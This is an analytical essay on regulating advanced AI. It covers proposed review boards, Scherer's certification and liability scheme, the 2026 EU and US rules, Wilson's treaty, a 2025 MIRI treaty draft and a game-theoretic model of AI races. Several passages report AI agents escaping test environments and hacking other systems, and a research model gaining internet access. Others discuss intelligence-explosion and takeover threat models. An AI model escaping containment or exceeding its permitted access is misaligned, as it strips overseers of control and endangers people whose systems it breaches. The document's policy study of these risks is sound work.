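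### Agencies, certificates and lawsuits

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the sociologist James Hughes wanted governments to regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, by making state agencies responsible for it and encouraging them to cooperate internationally, rather than by creating a special institution. State agencies have practical advantages over a new kind of board. Legislators know how to set up an agency, and an agency can inspect companies whether or not they take public money.

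Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) set out the most detailed scheme of this type. Scherer noted that agencies can employ specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone gets hurt, while a court has to wait for a lawsuit and then can consider only the facts of that case. But Scherer doubted that these strengths would fully carry over to AI. When a technology is young, often only the people building it understand it, and private companies will outbid a government for them. AI research had also changed direction several times in sixty years, so experts on one generation of systems might be poor judges of the next. And a federal agency must prepare an analysis, get White House approval and take public comments before it can issue a rule, by which time the product may be obsolete.

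Scherer therefore did not want the agency to have the power to ban AI, as the Food and Drug Administration can ban a drug. Instead the agency would certify systems as safe, and the certificate would change what happened in court:

- If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove that a company had been negligent. If the companies responsible had no money left, the agency would pay from a fund.
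- If an uncertified system on the market hurt someone, the companies would be liable even if they had been careful. The victim could collect the full amount from any company that had helped to develop, distribute, sell or operate it.

To get a certificate, a developer would give the agency the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests and judge the system by published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and whether humans could keep control of it. It could also limit a certificate to particular uses.

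Developers need to experiment before they apply, so Scherer proposed exempting testing from the stricter liability if it took place in a closed environment. The agency might, for example, bar testing on networked computers, in robots, or on machines above a certain level of computing power. Products already in commercial use a year before the law passed would normally be exempt too, but the agency could set up a separate process to review dangerous ones.

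If a company changed a certified system before it caused an injury, a judge would determine when the system stopped matching the version the agency had approved. Companies responsible for the system before that point would keep their protection, and those responsible afterward would face strict liability.

This is a clever way to deal with a regulator's ignorance, because the agency doesn't have to be certain enough to forbid anything, and a company that believes in its product can sell it uncertified and accept the cost. It could work well for ordinary accidents, but it works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a system with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. At Posner's price, the expected loss to the world is $600 million, but the company's expected loss would be only $50 even if a court survived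 to collect it.

Similar ideas are still being proposed. MeriTalk reports that the organization Fathom wants independent bodies to certify that AI companies meet a "heightened standard of care", which the companies could use as a defense in lawsuits. Fathom worries that a jury might otherwise have to reconstruct what a developer should have foreseen ten years earlier. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, but that leaving the standards to industry takes decisions about values away from the public.

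### One project under three schemes

A hypothetical company in 2012 has ten programmers and a few million dollars from private investors. It is building a program that learns to play video games from the screen image and the score, without being told the rules. The founders hope the same method will eventually learn anything. DeepMind, then a London start-up, published a similar system in 2013.

A review board of the kind Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, with the legal reach of a medical board, would never see the project, because the company takes no federal money. If a law extended the boards to companies, the founders would have to submit a plan before they started, and the experts would have to classify it. The experts would call it narrow AI that posed little threat if they judged it by the product, but they might decide it could lead to AGI if they considered the method, since the program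 can learn games that its makers never saw. If the founders were candid about their ambitions in the application, those might settle the question. The board would probably require supervision, and it would need to review the project again whenever the program improved.

Posner's board could regulate a private American company's AI project only if the law listed AI as a dangerous area, and Posner thought the danger was decades away. If AI were listed, the board would have to weigh the project's net benefit against the expected loss from extinction. Suppose the project would bring society $20 million more than it costs. If extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, the board should forbid the project if its chance of causing extinction is greater than one in 30 million. Nobody in 2012 could have said whether a game-playing program's risk was above or below that threshold. The board would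 also have had no authority over DeepMind, which was in another country.

Scherer's agency would not regulate the programmers' tests on isolated computers unless its rules set a very low limit on computing power. Once the game was on sale, the company could apply for a certificate but would have little reason to, since a computer opponent that plays too well doesn't injure anyone. The scheme would start to matter if a customer put the learning method into a delivery drone. A certificate for games would not cover the drone, and an injured pedestrian could sue every company involved.

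But if the founders kept improving the program without ever selling it, they would never need a certificate. If they followed the rules and something still went wrong, the testing exemption would protect them from strict liability. Many people at the time feared that a system would become powerful inside a laboratory before anyone sold it. Only Yampolskiy and Fox's board was designed to review every project early enough to prevent that, but its powers were the most vaguely defined of all the schemes.

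### Reviewers, lobbyists and rivals

The risk assessment for the Brookhaven collider suggests that any board would have struggled to judge the danger of an AGI project. According to Parson, the assessment put the upper limit on the risk at one in 500,000 per year, but different assumptions gave one in 50,000 and one in 500 billion, which differ by a factor of ten million. The physicists had good theories, plus the evidence of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Reviewers of an AGI project had nothing comparable, and, as Goertzel and Pitt had complained, no agreed line between narrow AI and AGI. A board in that position can't honestly report that a project is safe, but it can still do something useful, such as insisting on tests, isolation and another review before the next step.

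The choice of reviewers also matters. Brookhaven selected the four people who made its first safety assessment. Stone describes them as a theoretician and three particle physicists, all arguably with a career interest in the collider's success. Outsiders would have been more independent but might have understood less. This problem is worse in AI, because so much of the expertise is inside a few companies. Fathom's certifiers and Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would face a similar problem if companies could choose a lenient one.

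Sotala and Yampolskiy expected some established interest groups to lobby for faster AGI development and others for slower, depending on which they would profit from. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review, argued that politics would inevitably corrupt any federal agency's analysis. It proposed ending public funding for dangerous research instead. It argued that without public money the risk from the particle collider would disappear, because the government owned the collider and private investors had little reason to build one.

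That remedy is useless for AI, which private investors are eager to fund. The review considers a billionaire who builds an accelerator privately, and concedes in a note that probably nobody should be allowed to, because the harm could not be confined to people who consented. If even a critic of government accepts such a ban, the objection is mainly to who sits on the board.

To counter lobbying, Scherer proposed that the executive appoint the agency's governors, with legislative approval, and that the agency then be protected from electoral politics. But an independent agency is harder for voters to correct.

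The remaining objection is that review would let someone else take the lead, as McGinnis had argued a ban by the United States alone would. How much this matters depends on how heavily the review burdens developers. A few weeks of paperwork or a requirement to test on isolated machines would rarely decide a race, whereas a prohibition could. Unlike the other two schemes, Scherer's rules partly address this objection because they apply to what companies sell in a country, wherever they developed it. A foreign competitor would therefore need the same certificate to get the same protection. But the rules would not affect a foreign government that builds AGI for its own use.

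### Review in 2026

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) observed that AI arguably strains the traditional liability model, and that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had turned to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm in advance. But neither jurisdiction requires a company to get permission before starting an AI research project. The closest equivalent to the review board Yampolskiy and Fox proposed is inside AI companies.

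The leading developers have written safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the protections a model needs if tests show it has them. OpenAI describes its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, which neither Posner nor Yampolskiy and Fox clearly did. Reviewers can also test a real model instead of judging a plan. But because the model already exists by then, this review would come too late for a system that was dangerous during training.

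Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on August 18. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses served a similar purpose to a medical board's suspension of a study after unexpected harm. They are some evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop. But they were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to begin and when the problem was solved. Its reviewers work for OpenAI, much as Brookhaven chose its own assessors.

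State laws now give the frameworks some legal force. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers some activity inside the laboratory. However, each company writes its own framework, and a weak one is easier to follow.

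The law also gives no official the power to block a model. New York's legislature came closer to Posner's idea in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version now in law follows California's law, which has no such rule.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body discussed here. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Unlike the courts in Scherer's proposal, it doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Much of its leverage comes from companies wanting to sell in its territory, as with the agency Scherer proposed.

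The Commission may soon use these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defense. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the law's reach. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an agent breaking into other people's computers fits that description. The companies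 could reply that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that an escape is an accident. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale or use, which gives the Commission another argument. But it is unclear whether that duty covers a model that the provider has not yet put on the market.

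Europe's regulator could withdraw a dangerous product from sale. But if the companies are right, it would have little say over a more dangerous model that a company kept in its laboratory, which is also a weakness of Scherer's scheme.

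## An international treaty and when it could be agreed

No national regulator can stop another government from building AGI, so nearly everyone in the debate around 2012 thought that rules would have to be global. Some opposed rules for that reason. McGinnis made this argument against bans, as did Goertzel and Pitt. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, wanted international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value the long-term well-being of humans, but Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that he gave little detail. They called Grant Wilson's proposed treaty possibly the most detailed so far.

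### Why one country's rules would not be enough

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Wilson argued that dangerous research moves to wherever it is legal. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson also expected states to cut corners on safety if they were competing to finish first, and to resist any rule that handicapped only their own industry.

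Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

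Those estimates support a slightly weaker conclusion than people drew in 2012. Every country must eventually come under the rules, but an agreement between two countries could allow time to bring in the rest. That option was much harder to see when it seemed that a small team with ordinary computers might build AGI anywhere.

### Wilson's treaty

Wilson worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, and published his article in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* in 2013. His treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. He thought only bioengineering was an immediate danger, because in 2011 scientists had engineered a bird flu virus that spread easily among ferrets. He considered AI a later danger and gave it about four pages. But he expected the three fields to merge, and he wanted a treaty flexible enough to cover new dangers without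 new negotiations.

The treaty is based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments can or should act against a serious hazard before scientists are certain of it. Existing agreements use weak versions of this principle. Under the UN climate convention, states should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone action, but this does not oblige them to act. World Trade Organization rules let a country adopt stricter health measures than usual when the evidence is insufficient, so the level of protection differs from country to country. Wilson wanted to oblige every state to take precautions, because a catastrophe that began in the least careful state would reach all the others.

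This obligation needs a threshold, or states would have to regulate every speculative risk. Wilson would apply it when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeds the acceptable level. (He took the test from the European Commission, and the survey's wording is "reasonable level of concern".) A body of experts would decide whether such grounds exist. If so, all states would have to regulate the technology in roughly the same way, or even prohibit it until researchers know more. The treaty could then require developers to rebut the concern before they continue. Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground.

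If even further research couldn't establish the odds of a catastrophe, the experts would work out how to prevent the worst outcome, and states would have to take those steps if the cost was modest. Wilson suggests, for example, requiring an approved failsafe in every superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons. This assumes that engineers can build a failsafe that a superintelligence can't get around, which nobody knew how to do. The rule also wouldn't cover an AI that had no such control when people switched it on. Alternatively, Wilson would let the experts restrict a technology until evidence showed that the risk had fallen below the catastrophic level. For AGI in 2012, that would have meant an indefinite ban, because nobody could have produced the evidence.

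Wilson modeled the experts' powers on those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could require permits and reports, set technical limits, ban a technology outright, and punish violators whether or not anyone got hurt. He added several other safeguards:

- Scientists would have to train in the risks of their field and follow a code of conduct. National organizations modeled on American bar associations would punish violations, and members would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. This would apply to private research as well as public.
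- Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. States would keep the number of these laboratories low enough for regulators to oversee.
- Regulators would register and trace dangerous equipment. DNA synthesizers, for instance, could carry electronic locators and refuse to print dangerous sequences.
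- A review body would decide when publishing a result was too risky. Scientists would then remove the sensitive details and publish the rest.

These safeguards suit biology better than they suited the AI of 2012. Inspectors can find a virus laboratory and count its freezers, but a programmer working on AGI needed only a computer and some ideas. The equipment rule had no obvious counterpart in AI until training came to depend on thousands of specialized chips. The publication rule was more relevant, because AI researchers published their methods freely and a careless developer could use them as easily as a careful one. But removing the sensitive part of an algorithm may make it useless to other researchers, so the rule could suppress whole AI papers.

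### Who picks the experts, and what if they disagree?

Wilson says the body should be made up of scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society, with relevant expertise and a fair geographic spread, but he does not say who should choose them. His comparison with the Environmental Protection Agency does not answer this, because the US president nominates the agency's head and the Senate confirms the choice, and a treaty has no president or senate to do so. He also does not say how many experts must agree that there are reasonable grounds for concern.

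For AGI, these two gaps would have determined whether the treaty did anything. The AAAI panel of leading AI researchers was skeptical of the danger in 2009. A body drawn from the same people would probably have found no grounds for concern, while one drawn from the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford would have readily found some. Under a majority vote, the mainstream view would win and the treaty would do nothing about AGI. But if one or two worried experts were enough, opponents of almost any new technology could find a way to halt it.

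Wilson had studied a version of this problem in the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN built near Geneva. Opponents who feared that it might create a black hole or a strangelet went to courts in several countries and to the European Court of Human Rights, but every attempt failed. A US appeals court held that the plaintiff had no right to sue because he had shown at most "potential adverse consequences" and no credible threat of harm. Wilson complained that judges without scientific training had dismissed a minority opinion before it got a proper hearing, and that CERN's scientists had assessed the risks themselves.

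He proposed either a "science court" in each country or an international court open to ordinary citizens. The judges would preferably be lawyers who understood the science. National science courts would have to take minority scientific opinions into account, even untestable ones. For some activities, the developer would lose unless it could show there was no unacceptable risk.

This would have given people worried about AGI a hearing in 2012, when most experts disagreed with them. It might also have closed a harmless collider for years. Wilson would have a panel of judges settle the disagreement instead of a panel of experts, but doesn't address the hard question of how much weight a minority opinion should get.

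Member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote of all parties. If all 193 UN members joined, a government would need either 96 or 128 allies to overturn a ban. Amendments that passed by a similar vote would bind every member, including those that voted against them, a rule Wilson borrowed from the ozone treaty. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting this for a technology that both consider vital, and a treaty on AGI would be nearly useless without them.

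### Would danger bring states together?

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) looked for an organization that could sponsor the treaty. The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI fell outside its mandate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had scientific and economic influence but only 34 members, all developed countries. Wilson and Baum thought the best option might be a new international body that would first study emerging technologies and later draft a treaty.

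They also warned of "treaty fatigue". Some developing countries can't afford to administer any more treaties, and some developed ones dislike international law or don't want to spend more on it. Wilson and Baum suggested that the political will for a treaty might come from relentless campaigning, an imminent threat, or an actual catastrophe.

People disagreed about whether a threat would have that effect. Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors in 2010, thought an unprecedented danger could unite leaders who would otherwise not cooperate. There is some logic to this, because a country that loses control of an AGI endangers itself as well as its enemies, whereas building more missiles mainly endangers its enemies. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want everyone to stop.

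Mark Gubrud, who wrote about nanotechnology and military security, was more pessimistic in 1997. He argued that automation makes states more self-reliant and so less willing to cooperate. A country whose machines can produce nearly everything it needs depends less on foreign trade, so it has less to lose from a quarrel with its trading partners.

So far, countries have not become as self-reliant as Gubrud expected. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. No country can currently build frontier AI by itself. But this dependence has not made governments noticeably friendlier. The United States has used it to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and China has an emerging supply chain of its own.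 If China succeeds, it will be more self-reliant, as Gubrud expected, but more because of trade restrictions than automation.

Shulman's argument depends on what leaders believe, because governments have a reason to negotiate if they see AGI as a shared danger but a reason to race if they see it mainly as a prize. The same breakthrough could lead some governments to the first view and others to the second, which is roughly what Goertzel and Pitt expected.

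### The timing dilemma

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments would be unable to agree on AGI either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an event that made it obvious AGI was approaching. Before that moment, officials would see useful products and no reason to restrict them. If one country slowed down anyway, others would probably speed up to gain the economic benefits.

After that moment, governments would see a reason to act but would no longer have time. Negotiations are slow even over obvious threats such as nuclear weapons and pollution, and these would take place in the middle of a revolutionary breakthrough. While worried politicians negotiated, the countries still developing AGI would gain a growing advantage, so they would give up more by joining a ban the longer the talks went on.

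Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception, in which the breakthrough turned out to be largely an illusion because severe technical obstacles still lay between it and human-level AGI. Development would then stall while the public was still alarmed, and governments might have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Even then, Goertzel and Pitt expected violations to be much harder to detect than nuclear tests.

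Wilson's design suggests another solution, which Goertzel and Pitt did not discuss. States could sign a treaty early because they already feared engineered viruses, and apply it to AI later. The experts, inspectors and voting rules would be in place before the AGI Sputnik moment, leaving much less to negotiate afterward. But governments would have to sign an open-ended commitment to regulate technologies that did not exist yet. They never signed one, and when AI suddenly became a political issue in late 2022, diplomats had to start almost from nothing.

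### From ChatGPT to the 2026 midterms

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write text on almost any subject, is the best candidate for an AGI Sputnik moment. These were the main responses:

| Date | What happened | Did it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company agreed |
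| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks | No |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | EU governments gave the AI Act final approval | Binding duties, but only for the European market |
| January 2025 | A panel of experts published the first full International AI Safety Report | Information only |
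| February 2025 | The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit | No |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments | Information and talks only |
| February 2026 | India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi | No |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Binding, but only for the European market |
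| November 2026 | Democrats won both houses of the US Congress after AI became a campaign issue | Not yet |

The second half of the dilemma has held up well. Four years after ChatGPT, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system may be. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

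Diplomacy on AI safety also lost momentum. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. That gave Shulman's view some support. In Paris fifteen months later, the US vice president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the United States rejected a declaration that China signed. Governments had begun to talk about AI mainly as an economic opportunity, as Goertzel and Pitt had predicted.

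Even the fastest binding law was slow compared with the technology. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend held for those 44 months, developers would have needed less than a fiftieth as much computation by the end to reach the same ability.

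The first half of the dilemma proved less accurate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so at least one large government saw a reason to regulate AI before the public was excited about it. The original proposal mostly covered particular uses, such as hiring and policing. But because a bill was already under discussion, negotiators in 2023 could add rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and governments adopted the whole law about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Wilson hoped his treaty would work this way, with an old instrument extended to cover a new danger. The approach worked for 27 countries that already shared a legislature, a much easier case than the whole world.

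Goertzel and Pitt also expected some nations to ban AGI after the breakthrough while others proceeded. No major power has banned it. The slowdown they allowed for as an exception has not happened, so nobody knows whether governments would have used the extra time.

The biggest mistake people made around 2012 may have been to imagine that alarm about AI would come all at once. Many people came to believe AI was important because of ChatGPT, but most of them were not convinced that human-level AGI was near, and alarm has come in waves since then. In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

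The largest wave came in autumn 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention. AI then became a prominent issue in the US midterm elections. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI decided few races outside some local contests, but that strong federal legislation has become much more likely.

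A domestic law would still need President Trump's signature. For a formal treaty, the president would have to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent. The campaign issues also had little to do with catastrophe. Voters worried about electricity bills may well get a law about data centers, but that would not require an agreement with China.

The UN's scientific panel is the closest thing yet to Wilson's body of experts. Wilson didn't specify how the experts would be appointed. For the UN panel, the secretary-general proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. But the panel can only summarize the evidence. Its findings don't oblige anyone to act, however alarming they are, which is probably why so many governments could agree to create it.

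### A treaty draft from 2025

MIRI once gave Friendly AI much higher priority than treaties, but it has since changed its position. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published the full text of a proposed agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

Other groups have written drafts too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, found that they typically limit training compute, generally at a lower threshold than existing laws use. In a draft by Miotti and Wasil, member states would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limit. The MIRI draft is detailed enough to compare with Wilson's proposal clause by clause.

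| | Wilson | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and later dangers | Superintelligence |
| Who decides | A body of experts, which member states can overrule by vote | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body under it |
| What triggers duties | "Reasonable grounds for concern" | Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval; above 10^24 it is forbidden |
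| What states must do | Regulate or suspend the technology | Enforce the limits and put large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities |
| Researchers | Training, a code of conduct and a duty to report colleagues | Interviews, monitoring of employment, and penalties for forbidden research |
| Publication | Remove sensitive details | No publishing, teaching or funding of forbidden research |
| Disputes | Science courts or an international court | A reply in 36 hours, an explanation within five days, then the council |
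| Violations | Fines, injunctions and liability | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |
| States that stay out | No special penalty | In general, no AI chips or chipmaking equipment |

The most useful change in the MIRI draft is what triggers the duties. Wilson's experts would have to agree that a technology was worrying before any duties applied, while the MIRI draft sets numerical limits in its text, so the duties begin as soon as the agreement takes effect. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is as hard to test as ControlAI's definition. But regulators would rarely need to apply the definition, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

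The drawback is a very low limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the main threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

Under the draft, the council appoints a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. For training runs between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and give written approval. If they disagree, the training does not go ahead, whereas under Wilson's treaty a deadlock among the experts would probably have let the research continue.

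The vetoes could, however, obstruct inspections and enforcement. Any country can ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council has to approve it by consensus. Since the council at first consists only of the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a ruling that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly compensates by having both countries keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. It also lets any member take "protective actions", including military ones, on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The council reviews these actions, but again by consensus. So between the two countries that matter most, the agreement relies on mutual suspicion and the threat of force, much as if there were no council. The draft allows the council to expand, and adding a third member with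 no frontier AI industry might help.

Wilson's treaty treats all states equally, which is fairer to the roughly 190 countries that would have no vote on the MIRI council, but it gives the great powers little reason to join. The MIRI draft offers access to chips only to members. Wilson could not have used that incentive in 2012, because AI did not yet depend on hardware that so few companies could make.

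The two proposals differ most in how they treat research. Wilson wanted to avoid stifling science and mostly asked researchers to be careful. Scher and colleagues would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but would leave applications such as medical diagnosis alone. They say they dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. If training keeps getting three times as efficient every year, then in a little over four years, training at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as training at the forbidden threshold does now. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits until they were inspecting home computers. The draft relies on the profession being small, since the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers.

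This would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and the boundary between permitted and restricted research would be difficult to maintain. A better method for training medical models may also be a better method for training general ones. The technical body would constantly have to rule on such cases, so it would face the problem of distinguishing narrow AI from AGI, which Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could solve. But officials could decide case by case and change their minds, instead of writing one definition into law.

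Scher and colleagues accept much of the timing dilemma. They say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that waiting will make the agreement harder to enforce because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities. They therefore propose to reach it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now. They also want a full draft ready, so that negotiators can start from it if leaders become frightened.

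That would save some time, but probably not the time needed to settle the hardest questions, which are how much power each country gets and whose chips foreign inspectors may examine. A research institute can't settle those for the American and Chinese governments.

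## Why states and companies might race instead

A government that can't get a treaty on acceptable terms may try to build AGI before anyone else does. People who doubted regulation around 2012 usually expected such a race, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examined how AI differs from the nuclear case. Two years later, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to reach.

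### What a lead of a few months could be worth

Shulman and Armstrong worried that a state would launch a crash program, gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind would then lag by many generations of technology. This worried them more than AI weapons such as drones, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

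Suppose AI made military research a hundred times faster. A country with a six-month lead would gain fifty years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival began to speed up, roughly the difference between the armed forces of 1962 and those of 2012. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap that large might let the leader safely disarm rivals that had nuclear weapons, though a lead of one generation of technology probably would not.

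They used the history of nuclear weapons to judge whether a government could get months ahead in AI. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs three to eight years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years even though its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven even though it had been a partner in the project. By this standard, a lead of a few months is a modest assumption. But a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas one that steals a finished AI program needs only computers to run it.

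Nuclear weapons also differed in the danger of an accident during development. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Because the risk looked tiny, we can learn little from this episode about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a large risk.

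Shulman and Armstrong expected leaders to face that choice with AI. An accident would threaten everyone, but most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner, so each state would have a reason to accept more risk than is good for the world. They gave two examples of how speed could reduce safety. More computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but humans could no longer supervise them in detail. Systems that had to make decisions at that speed would also need very general methods of reasoning, which are harder to predict. The states most likely to take the lead would be the ones that thought the risk was low or didn't care about it.

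Proponents of AI regulation thought an AI treaty would be more valuable than a nuclear one. When one more country gets nuclear weapons, the others can still deter it or rely on a nuclear-armed ally. If one country starts an intelligence explosion, the others could be harmed by an accident or fall under that country's control, perhaps permanently.

AI is useful in peacetime, so restricting it would mean giving up large benefits immediately. Inspectors would have to watch researchers and computers across whole countries. Punishment would also be less of a threat. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb, but a country that secretly completes an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help enforce safety rules.

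### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the problem as a game between n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
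- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, because precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is its "enmity" toward the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

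The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions gains them little. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by d = 0.2, and e = 0.5. The leader would like to take full precautions. But if it does, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected value of almost 0.8. Letting the leader win safely is worth only 0.5 to the follower, so the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

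This goes on until the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4. To win, the follower would now have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, and winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.2, because the leader has a 40 percent chance of a success that the follower values at 0.5. The follower therefore stops trying to overtake, and the leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

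In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity (d/e), up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays at 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The example also shows when the teams would want a treaty. If e = 0.5 and both teams could trust an agreement to take full precautions, the leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if e = 1, the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to sign.

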